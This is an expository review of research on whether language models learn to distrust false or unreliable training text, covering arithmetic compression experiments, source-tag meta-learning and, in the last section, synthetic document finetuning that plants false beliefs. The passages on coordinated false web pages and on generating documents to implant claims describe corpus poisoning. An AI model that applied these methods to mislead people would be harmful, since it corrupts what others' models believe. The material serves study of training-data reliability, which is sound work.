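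Another experiment varied the number of constants a false rule required from 1 to 64. If models penalised long descriptions, the family share should have risen with the number of constants, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that models favour truth more strongly as errors become harder to compress. He now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments rather than something they measured.

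### When a model can predict the error

A further experiment suggests that the deciding factor is whether the model can predict which error will appear. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on arithmetic texts, half of them correct, and varied how he generated the wrong answers. In one version, he drew each wrong answer at random from about 17 possibilities. In another, he added an offset to the correct answer, using the last digit of one number in the problem to pick the offset from a fixed table of ten. If the digit was 7, for instance, the answer might always be too high by 12. He calls such a digit a *selector*, and a model can learn to use it.

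| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models failed to learn | 56.1% | 54.8% | not run | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule throughout | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The figures are family shares, and a model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the truth about 50%. The truth's share was roughly five points higher when errors were random and up to seven points lower when they depended on one visible digit. When the errors depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose to between 48% and 49%.

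The wrong answers in the second row followed an exact formula, but the models couldn't work it out, so correct answers kept the same advantage they had over random errors. Whether real errors are scattered enough for a model to favor correct answers therefore depends on the model. A stronger one might find the pattern, and correct answers could then lose their advantage.

The last row does not show that these models believed the false system. At 474 million parameters, the averages imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer and 24% to the wrong answer the selector picked. The rest went to other wrong answers that would not have appeared in the corpus for that problem. The models may just have been less sure of their arithmetic. Krestnikov can't rule this out, because he kept only the ratios between probabilities and the random and one-digit corpora contained different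 problems.

The larger models also had only two runs per condition, or in one case one, and training covered less than half of the corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design based on GPT-2 scored 51.2% against random errors, too close to 50% to count as an advantage. All the results in the table come from arithmetic. One type of false rule also breaks the pattern. When an error added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem, the correct answer still scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and nobody has explained why. Krestnikov makes no claims about the large models that companies release.

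Mathematics is also unusually favourable to the hypothesis because a rule connects its right answers. No rule connects one person's birthday to another's, so a true birthday is no easier to predict than a false one. If the two appear equally often, compression does not favour the true one. Krestnikov ran one experiment on ordinary text, consistently replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs, which is close to chance. Each paragraph had only one false version, so the pairwise test is fair, though the false paragraphs were usually longer.

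### Learning what kind of author is writing

Krestnikov deliberately removed any sign of who wrote each solution, but an earlier theory relies on such signs. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that authors who tend to be right share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that predicts text learns to group these authors into a truthful type, which the paper calls a *persona*, and to continue a text as that type would. On this account, a model may repeat a myth because the question sounds like something from a site that spreads myths.

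They tested this by training Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to part of TruthfulQA, then asking it unrelated questions from the same set. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about climate, so any improvement should come from something more general. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help.

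The result is encouraging for anyone who wants doubt to carry over to new topics, but the model could have improved simply by learning to say "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false and that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect there, cutting the share to 31%.

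The same researchers then trained tiny models on invented arithmetic to see where a truthful type might come from. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, assigned at random, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false meaning. Each equation began with its author's name. In one corpus, authors A and B were usually right about all four operators and author C was usually wrong. The model was also given equations by new authors for three of the operators, and then had to predict what those authors would write for the fourth.

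The model predicted that a new author who had been right three times would be right again, and that one who had been wrong three times would be wrong again. In a second corpus, each established author was right about only two operators, with little overlap between authors, so there was no generally truthful group. The model now predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar established author was wrong about it.

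A model can therefore extend trust from one topic to another only if sources in its corpus that are accurate on one tend to be accurate on the other. If the sites that are right about medicine are often wrong about economics, training will teach it to trust them only on medicine, as calibrated skepticism would require. The experiment makes this easy by naming every author, but on the web a model usually has to infer the author from the text.

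Joshi and colleagues also found that the model held both the true and the false answer in its internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. If larger models do the same, later training may only need to change which answer the model gives. Joshi and colleagues left open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text, which Krestnikov later investigated.

Pretrained models treat writing style as a sign of reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model favoured the newspaper's facts 64% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over badly spelled text 60% of the time. Each fact had only two versions, so splitting doesn't distort these figures.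 Neither version was true, so the model's preference can only have come from what it had learned about each style.

The researchers think models favour features that usually appear in texts that agree with the rest of the corpus. In support of this, they made models prefer one group of invented newspapers by having other texts agree with it more often. A style common in texts that agree with the majority is a reasonable guide to truth when the majority is right, but it is easy to imitate.

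### How an internal signal of truth can arise

Several research groups have trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Language models are trained without truth labels, so it isn't obvious why they would represent the difference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on style. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, recognising one helps a model predict the next. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

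They built a corpus in which every example states two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both facts are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that doesn't notice whether the first fact is right has to hedge on the second. If there are many possible answers, noticing lowers its average penalty on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

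With natural logarithms, the saving is 0.69 when half the examples are false and 0.056 when 1% are. The reward for detecting falsehood is therefore small but not zero in a mostly accurate corpus.

A one-layer model trained with 1% of examples false learned in two stages. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and it predicted the right second fact with near certainty even after a false first one. A probe found a signal of truth only after about 7,500 batches, around the same time that the model became less certain after a false statement. The model compared the answer in the text with the one it had memorised. Their effects roughly cancelled when they matched, but a mismatch left a remainder that made the next prediction less confident.

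This mechanism compares the text with a memorised answer, so it can't help with a topic on which the model has learned nothing, such as a data void that a hostile group fills first. Ravfogel and colleagues also say that "truth" in their model means the most common answer in training, so a model of this kind would mark a correct statement as false if most of its corpus contradicted it.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B assigned the right answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, could complete 44% of facts at step 5,000 and 88% at the end. A probe's score for telling true contexts from false ones rose more slowly, from 0.65 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But the two stages overlapped, and the researchers found no sign that Pythia used the same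 internal mechanism as their small model.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 articles with labels on 71,274 mentions of events, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation is labelled false even though the article is accurate. Clusters of such events are therefore little evidence that errors cluster.

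Steady improvement on simple facts could also hide trouble with harder ones. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of OLMo 3, an open model, on surprising truths and common misconceptions. The prompt gave obvious examples, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, each labelled "true" or "false". The model then had to label the harder claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

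Performance jumped up and down between neighbouring copies. On an arithmetic test in the same paper, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% while training on about 40 billion more tokens. The obvious examples fit both "true" and "sounds true", so a model that picked the second reading hadn't necessarily lost any knowledge. But if the reading it picked depended this much on when training stopped, a good result from one copy would be weak evidence about the next. Wen and colleagues found that larger models were reliable on more of the tests, but their scores still jumped suddenly on harder ones.

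### A coordinated falsehood and an unpopular truth

If a company pays for 1,000 web pages that all make the same false claim about a rival's drug, compression won't lead a model to reject the claim, because the pages agree with each other. The number of pages then matters a great deal. When 60% of the solutions in one of Krestnikov's corpora followed a single false rule, a small model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90% of pairs. Repeating one false story should therefore influence a model more than telling several conflicting ones, which training would discount more easily.

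The author-type account predicts that the campaign's success depends on who seems to have written the pages. If the pages resemble other hoax sites, the model can learn the claim as something that unreliable authors say. If they read like news reports, or the company places the claim on sites that are otherwise accurate, the model will tend to treat it as true. The account by Ravfogel and colleagues predicts that the model will treat the claim as false as long as it contradicts a more common answer. Once the false answer becomes the more common one, the model will start to treat the correction as the error. None of these theories predicts that the model will be protected on a topic where the company's pages are the only ones.

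Real falsehoods may be easier to catch than these theories suggest because they have to fit with other facts. When Krestnikov added checks that tied his false rules to other kinds of problem, models preferred the right answer in 61% to 71% of pairs, depending on model size. He didn't measure the family share here, so the result is only suggestive.

A model has more trouble learning a true claim when most of its training text contradicts it. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most doctors blamed stress and acid. A model trained on medical text from that time would have seen one consistent wrong explanation far more often than the right one. Compression would not favor the right explanation in this case, though it might if the critics had disagreed with each other. With four different random errors for every right solution,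 Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model still gave the right one 36% of the probability, or 31% on problems where all the answers were equally long. Frequency alone would give it 20%.

Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism would mark Marshall and Warren's claim as false and make the model less confident in any accurate statements that came after it. The author-type account suggests a model could do better on truths that careful authors accept and the public doesn't. TruthfulQA tests many such truths, and Alpaca's improvement on it is some evidence that a model can learn to give the careful minority's answers. But the doctors who blamed ulcers on stress also wrote in medical journals, and nothing in their style would have shown that they were wrong.

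## Experiments with labelled sources

When a text's style doesn't show whether it is reliable, a source label could still help a model, provided the model learns how reliable that source is. Ordinary training might teach this. Suppose statements from one website consistently help a model predict other text, while statements from another don't. The model could start to learn more of what the first site publishes, including claims that nothing else in the corpus confirms.

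In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect, which they call *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody designs the training to produce it.

### Aliases, definitions and two random tags

A pretrained model already associates Wikipedia and the message board 4chan with different kinds of text, so an experiment that used their names couldn't separate old habits from new ones. The researchers used random strings as labels instead. They built their training text in these steps:

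1. Take 4,000 famous people and give each a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. Write six questions and answers about each person under the alias. To "What did xyz do?" the answer is "Queen". The other questions ask for gender, nationality, region, and dates of birth and death.
3. Write definitions that link an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and open each one with a tag, a random string of six characters.
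4. Put one tag only on definitions that agree with the answers, and a different tag only on definitions that don't.

The first tag is the *reliable tag* and the second is the *unreliable tag*. An unreliable definition might give "abc" as an alias for Socrates, while the answers fit a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. "True" here means only that a definition agrees with the answers, because the aliases have no meaning outside the experiment.

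Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, so the model could use a definition to answer a question only by storing the information in its weights. The researchers also gave dates only as a decade or century, because an exact birthday would identify a person about as well as a definition does.

Training then ran in two stages, with different people in each:

| Stage | People | Definitions | Questions in the training text |
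|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | True, with the reliable tag | Five per person |
| First | 1,000 | False, with the unreliable tag | Five per person |
| First | 400 | None | Five per person |
| First | 400 | None, and real names instead of aliases | Five per person |
| Second | 320 | True, with the reliable tag | None |
| Second | 320 | True, with the unreliable tag | None |
| Second | 320 | True, with a tag the model had never seen | None |
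| Neither | 240 | None | None |

All the definitions in the second stage are true, so the groups differ only in their tags. The stage also has no questions, so a model would gain nothing during training by learning more from definitions with the reliable tag. Any difference between the groups must come from what the first stage did to the model.

### What carried over to new definitions

The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia 20 times, with new aliases, tags and groups each time. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched an acceptable one.

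After the first stage, they tested the model on the sixth question about each person, which they had kept out of training. Compared with aliases that had no definition, the model did better on aliases with true definitions and slightly worse on aliases with false ones. So it had absorbed some of the false definitions too, although five answers about the same alias contradicted each one. The researchers suspect that it simply linked words that appeared together.

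The main result came from the second stage, where the model internalised the new definitions more when they carried the reliable tag. If a definition with that tag said that "bgn" was Darwin, the model was more likely to answer that bgn was a scientist. When the unreliable tag accompanied a definition of "qwe" as Marie Curie, the model was more likely to fall back on a guess such as "king", since the data contained many royals. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was larger when they asked directly, "What is the name of xyz?", although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

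The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it later used one kind more than the other. This is closer to doubt than the effect of a loss penalty is.

The result passes part of the easiest transfer test, which uses new claims from a known source. The full test also needs false claims, but every definition in the second stage was true. The model's doubt about the unreliable tag therefore only made it answer fewer questions correctly, although the doubt was reasonable because every earlier definition with that tag had been false. The experiment measures how much a label changes learning, not whether the change makes the model's beliefs more accurate.

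### A tag the model had never seen

The first version of the work, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), compared only the two familiar tags. A gap between them could mean that the model had learned to trust one, doubt the other, or both. The 2024 version added the never-seen tag as a baseline.

A well-calibrated model would trust the new tag less than the reliable one and more than the unreliable one, since it has seen one source that was always right and one that was always wrong. But when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with the new tag, then on those with the reliable tag, and worst on those with the unreliable tag.

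Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they don't know why. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount tagged definitions, and some of the discount for the unreliable tag carried over to the reliable one. Or perhaps the first stage taught the model to associate both familiar tags with questions about jobs and dates, which made the tags less useful for a question about names, a kind the model had never practised. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

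When the researchers trained the model on both sets of documents together instead of one after the other, the ranking changed, and the reliable tag beat the new one. This is encouraging, because pretraining also mixes sources together from the start. But in joint training the new tag isn't new in the same sense, because the model sees it from the first pass through the data, alongside the evidence about the other two tags. The researchers also consider this version less clean, because they can't tell how learning one set affected learning the other.

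The two-stage version more closely matches the case of a developer who finetunes a model on labelled examples to teach it doubt, and later trains it on new web pages. The answers to the direct questions suggest that such a model might trust a new site more than one with a perfect record. A hoax site could then escape a bad reputation by changing its address. The clearest evidence from this experiment therefore points to failure on the new-source test.

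### When the label and the evidence disagree

Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers varied how consistently one tag marked correct definitions and the other marked incorrect ones. When definitions with either tag were correct half the time, the model did not use the tags and internalised definitions according to whether they agreed with the answers. As the tags became more informative, the difference in how strongly the model internalised definitions with each tag grew.

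When the reliable tag was right for 95% of its aliases and the unreliable tag for 5%, the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. The label influenced the model more than the answers it had seen.

Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. Someone who knows only that the source is right 95% of the time should start at odds of 19 to 1 that abc is Socrates. Suppose an answer such as "the UK" is ten times as likely if abc is not Socrates as if he is, which is generous to the definition. Two independent answers of that kind bring the odds to 19 to 100, or a credence of about 16%. The model had five answers, and although they overlap somewhat, together they should have been enough to conclude that abc is not Socrates.

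This may reflect poor reasoning more than too much trust. To notice the conflict, the model has to connect several documents about abc with what it knows about Socrates, and it was bad at making such connections. When the definition was false, it never named the person the answers described. A stronger model might see the contradiction and overrule the label. Still, a developer who adds labels to a corpus would want to check for this, since a model with the same habit would hold on to a respected newspaper's error despite several facts that refute it.

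A much smaller experiment points the other way. The researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on aliases that stood for numbers and on questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The effect of the tags was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. With more questions per alias, the model's accuracy could reach 99%, and the definitions stopped making any difference. Labels seem to matter most for claims on which a model has little other evidence, which are also the claims on which a bad label would do the most harm.

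### Word order, size and other models

The effect depended on the order of the tag, the alias and the name. It appeared when the definition ended with the person's name, as in "tag, xyz, Cleopatra" or "xyz, tag, Cleopatra". When the alias came after the name, the model did very badly on the direct questions and the tag made no difference. This fits a known weakness called the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. When the tag came last, as in "xyz, Cleopatra, tag", the effect disappeared on the direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. A label at the bottom of a web page might therefore have less effect than the same label at the top, although six arrangements of three short strings are weak evidence about web pages.

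The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger models of another open family, GPT-Neo. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. The trend is partly explained by the fact that a model can't use the definition "abc is Socrates" to work out where abc lived unless it knows where Socrates lived.

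The evidence that the effect also occurs in T5, a model with a different design, is weaker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list it as a replication, but they write in their appendix that the results of one version are unclear because accuracy was falling, and that neither effect seems to be present in another. A more convincing test with images showed that the effect isn't limited to language. An image-recognition network learned to treat patterns of pixels as tags, and the effect grew with the number of examples.

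All these models are far weaker than those in use in late 2026. The trend with size suggests that newer models should respond more strongly to labels, but in later experiments that planted false claims through further training, a document's apparent credibility mattered little. The earlier work also used only toy text, and its researchers call testing on realistic training data an important next step.

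### Two explanations

One explanation starts from *gradients*. A gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. Training on a definition moves the weights against its gradient. If the step is small and of size η, the loss on a question about the same alias changes by roughly

change in question loss ≈ −η (g_definition · g_question)

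where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the sum is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are unrelated, the model can learn the definition by heart and answer no better than before. (The formula describes the simplest kind of training. The experiments used a more elaborate update rule, so it is only a guide.)

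Training on small random batches tends to move a model towards weights at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. The *gradient alignment* hypothesis is that, in the first stage, this tendency aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions. Aligning unreliable definitions in the same way would do more harm, because the answers to their questions contradict them. In the second stage, new definitions with the reliable tag benefit from the alignment.

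The researchers measured the gradients for second-stage people before the model had trained on any text about them. Definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with their questions, as measured by both the product in the formula and the angle between the gradients. The squared distance between the gradients showed no difference, or possibly a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers thought this was because the reliable tag produced larger gradients.

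The researchers also varied the number of documents in each batch. The pressure towards agreement should weaken as batches grow, and the effect of the tags did weaken, until it nearly vanished when a batch contained almost the whole dataset. But the model also did worse at everything with batches that large, so this result doesn't establish the cause. The gradient measurements are limited too, because by the formula, saying that a definition is aligned with its questions is nearly the same as saying that learning it will help to answer them. The measurements show that the first stage prepared the model to learn differently, but not why.

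The other explanation, *selective retrieval*, is that the model discounts unreliable definitions when it answers. On this account, the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways. It learns in the first stage that looking up the reliable ones helps, and it keeps doing so for new definitions.

To test the hypothesis that the model checks a definition's tag before deciding whether to use the definition, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity while it read a question about an alias. If the hypothesis were right, that activity should carry some trace of the tag. The probes couldn't tell which tag a definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition, in the standard word order, but they could when the alias came before the tag. The effect appeared with both word orders, so it can't depend on the kind of trace the probes were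 looking for. Krasheninnikov, in a July 2024 post with the same title as the paper, calls the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

A weaker version is still possible, in which the model retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored and gets noise when nothing is there. A simple probe can also miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form. But if the label mainly affects the model during learning, errors from a trusted source may be harder to correct later. Suppose a trusted journal turns out to have published fraudulent studies. A model that had kept track of which claims came from the journal could discount them all at once, but one that had only learned more from the journal would hold them as plain facts, without a label it could use to discount them.

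The researchers think it is helpful to picture the model as having learned that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not", though this wouldn't have predicted the result, because a model can understand a negation without changing how it learns. They also skipped the first stage and trained a model on definitions that used the words "is" or "is not" in place of the tags. The model took in the "is" definitions better when questions asked for names. On questions about a person's country or other attributes, it did no better after "is" than after "is not", so a denial in plain English didn't reliably keep the denied claim from influencing later answers.

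Doubt was easier to teach in a variant that put each definition in the prompt, directly before the question, in both training and testing. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never seen. It had to learn the value of each tag from examples rather than from a statement in the prompt about the source's reliability. Because doubt was easier to teach this way, the result supports distinguishing doubt while reading a prompt from doubt while learning from training text.

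### TechNews and BusinessNews

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar experiment on a much larger model, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They mainly studied whether a model could learn facts about its own testing from its training text. Since that text would contain mistaken and outdated claims about AI systems, they also asked whether a model could learn which sources to believe.

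The experiment used 60 fictional chatbots and two fictional news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Each outlet described what every chatbot does, and the two always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet attached, which matched one outlet's account and served as evidence that it was right. An outlet's reliability was the share of these unlabelled descriptions that it matched, so if TechNews was 75% reliable, BusinessNews was 25% reliable.

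The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do. It had seen only the two conflicting reports about each of them.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. TechNews sounds like the better authority on chatbots, and the model slightly favoured it even in the top row, the control, where TechNews's record gave no reason to. This preference is too small to explain the results in the other rows.

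This experiment is a fairer test of discernment than the one with aliases, because the model had to choose between claims from two equally familiar outlets. In the 75% condition, one in four of the unlabelled descriptions had contradicted TechNews, but the model still correctly chose TechNews's claim nearly every time.

A model can match TechNews more often than TechNews is right without having too high a credence in it. If the model gave TechNews a 75% chance of being right and always answered with its best guess, it would match TechNews 100% of the time. To match it only 75% of the time, the model would have to choose the less likely answer in a quarter of cases. To check calibration, an experimenter would need the probabilities that the model assigned to the two descriptions. If it assigned 92% to a source that is right 75% of the time, its expected Brier score would be 0.216, where lower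 is better. That is worse than the 0.188 it would get with a credence of 75%, but better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to each description.

The experiment tested new claims from two known outlets, so it can't show how the model would treat an unfamiliar one. The model also only had to recall a description, not use it. Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but they call the early results inconclusive.

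In other experiments, they trained models on descriptions such as "Pangolin answers in German", with no conflicting sources, and then asked the models to respond as Pangolin would. With 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot, GPT-3 scored no more than 6% across seven such tasks, against 2% for the untrained model. With 300 different wordings, it reached 17%. Even the smallest models they tried could learn to recall the descriptions. When the model had to combine two facts, the company that made a chatbot and the task it performed, the best score was 9%. If a model can barely act on undisputed claims, it may also fail to act on a learned preference between two disputed ones. This is the new-task problem again. Newer models are much better at using what they know, so they would need to be tested separately.

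### Useful text and true text

In all these experiments, the model could judge a source's reliability only by whether it agreed with other training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore come to trust a conspiracy theory that has a lot of supporting text. Someone who planted false definitions could also plant matching answers, and the model would learn to treat the source as highly reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues did roughly this with their invented newspapers.

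Other uses of labels depend even less on truth. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can store. A model trained only on these biographies, seeing each fact 100 times, stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Then they diluted the corpus. Only an eighth of the text now came from the useful biographies. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so many that each of them appeared less than once on average. With the same 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less of the useful material. Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography recovered most of the loss:

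| Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of storage without the token | Loss with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |

The baseline for both rows is 100 exposures and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to "wikipedia.org" written at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and they suggest adding the domain name to every page in a corpus. The model would then identify which sites are worth learning from, so nobody would have to rate them.

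The junk consisted of biographies like the useful ones, not falsehoods, and the model had no use for them because they almost never came up again. When the researchers filled the same seven-eighths of the corpus with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the junk did not reduce how much the model learned of the useful facts, even without a token. The token therefore marked text that was worth storing, whether or not it was true. By this standard, a propaganda outlet that repeats the same few hundred lies across thousands of pages would also be worth storing, and its domain name would be a reason to learn more from it. The researchers also proposed, but did not test, extending the method from one token to millions of domain names, many of which have a mixture of good and bad pages.

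Adding a web address to each training page has a more general appeal, because it turns the source into something that the model can use to predict the text. If s is the address, the loss becomes

L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | s, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 pages about knuckles wrongly say that cracking them causes arthritis. Suppose that 70 of the 100 pages are on forums, where 65 are wrong, and 30 are on hospital sites, where 5 are wrong. A model that is given each page's address can assign the false answer a probability of 93% on a forum and 17% on a hospital site. Its average penalty falls from 0.61 to 0.32. This is a big improvement by the usual measures of training, and the model's predictions clearly contain some information about which sources are right.

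But a person who asks about knuckles doesn't normally begin with a web address. If the model has also trained on pages without addresses, and they have the same mixture of answers, it will still give the false answer a probability of 70%. Someone could draw out the model's knowledge by typing a hospital's address before the question, or by training the model further to favour the answers found on hospital sites. The lower loss alone doesn't show that the model will use this knowledge, so an experiment on doubt has to ask the question without the label.

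Labels might also teach a model to name the document where it learned a fact, if the developer puts an identifier at the end of each training document. This would help auditors, since the tracing tools in *DataDignity* often missed the source. But a model can name its source correctly and still not doubt it. When asked about the herb for blood pressure, it might recommend the herb and cite the seller's website without indicating that the seller's interest is a reason to doubt the claim.

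## Experiments that plant false claims by further training

Most of the experiments with labels used invented aliases and chatbots that the models had no earlier information about. A model has more reason to doubt a claim that contradicts what it already knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted such claims, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, and then tested how firmly the model held them.

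These experiments tested whether developers could control what a model believes, for the sake of safety research. A model that accepted a falsehood therefore counted as a success, though the same result is a failure for anyone who wants models to doubt their training text.

### Forty thousand documents from one description

Their method, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains a model further on many machine-written documents that assume a chosen claim is true:

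1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting reasons.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them once.
3. Put a short tag at the top of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Continue next-token training on the mixture.

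The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained to answer questions. For each claim, the researchers trained a separate copy on 40,000 documents about the claim and 40,000 web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens on a single claim, and cost about $80 to generate. There were 24 claims in four classes. (The cutoff is the date at which a model's pretraining text ends.)

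| Class | Claims | Example | What the model knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Some reports of what really happened |
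| After the cutoff | 5 | A rising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

All 40,000 documents about a claim elaborate one invented description, so together they should count as about as much evidence as one report. When the researchers asked the original Llama how machine-written a sample of the documents looked, it rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, but it still learned the claims from training on the documents.

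### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, or how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as if the claim were true. They assessed belief depth by generality, robustness and internal representation.

*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. In the cake example, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The finetuned models used most planted claims in all three kinds of task, but used egregious claims less on practical tasks. Belief in the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the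 false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model repeated the claim about as readily on direct questions but used it much less in indirect reasoning. A propaganda campaign that places a lie in textbooks, news reports and product manuals might therefore affect a model's reasoning more than one that copies the same article everywhere.

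*Robustness* is whether the belief survives when someone challenges it or asks the model to think again.

*Internal representation* is whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. A probe trained on ordinary facts classed most planted claims, though not the most egregious ones, as true and their correct versions as false. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 true and 20 false claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on all but one topic, then tested them on the topic left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all of those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it.

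So the model usually kept some internal difference between planted falsehoods and truths, and further training might teach it to use that difference. But the difference isn't necessarily disbelief. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text does, and the researchers think the probes partly picked up on that.

The scoring also leaves out doubt that a model expresses by hedging or declining to answer. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't clearly fit either. If 40 of 100 answers asserted the claim, 10 gave the truth and 50 hedged, the reported rate of belief would be 80%. On direct questions about events after the cutoff, the original model declined to answer half the time and the finetuned models 20% of the time, and the scores exclude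 all of these refusals. The scores are therefore good evidence of which side a model takes, but weak evidence of how likely it thinks the claim is.

### Asking the model to think again

Before some questions, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This warning only slightly lowered the model's belief in the false claims. For comparison, they had also taken a model without this finetuning and tried to convince it of each claim through its *system prompt*, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. The same warning made that model abandon many of the claims.

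The difference is plausible because a model can compare a claim in its prompt with what it learned earlier, but the finetuned model has no list of its recent training documents and may not be able to identify the older of two conflicting answers. When the researchers asked the models to name the false information they had been trained on, the version with the tag and the web pages almost never could. A full test of doubt would also include the warning before questions whose usual answers are true.

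The researchers also showed the models a passage containing the planted claim and asked what was false in it. The models usually failed to find the error unless the claim was egregious. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It evidently still had the right law but didn't use it until told to look for mistakes. Models were also somewhat better at rejecting false answers when told that another model had written them.

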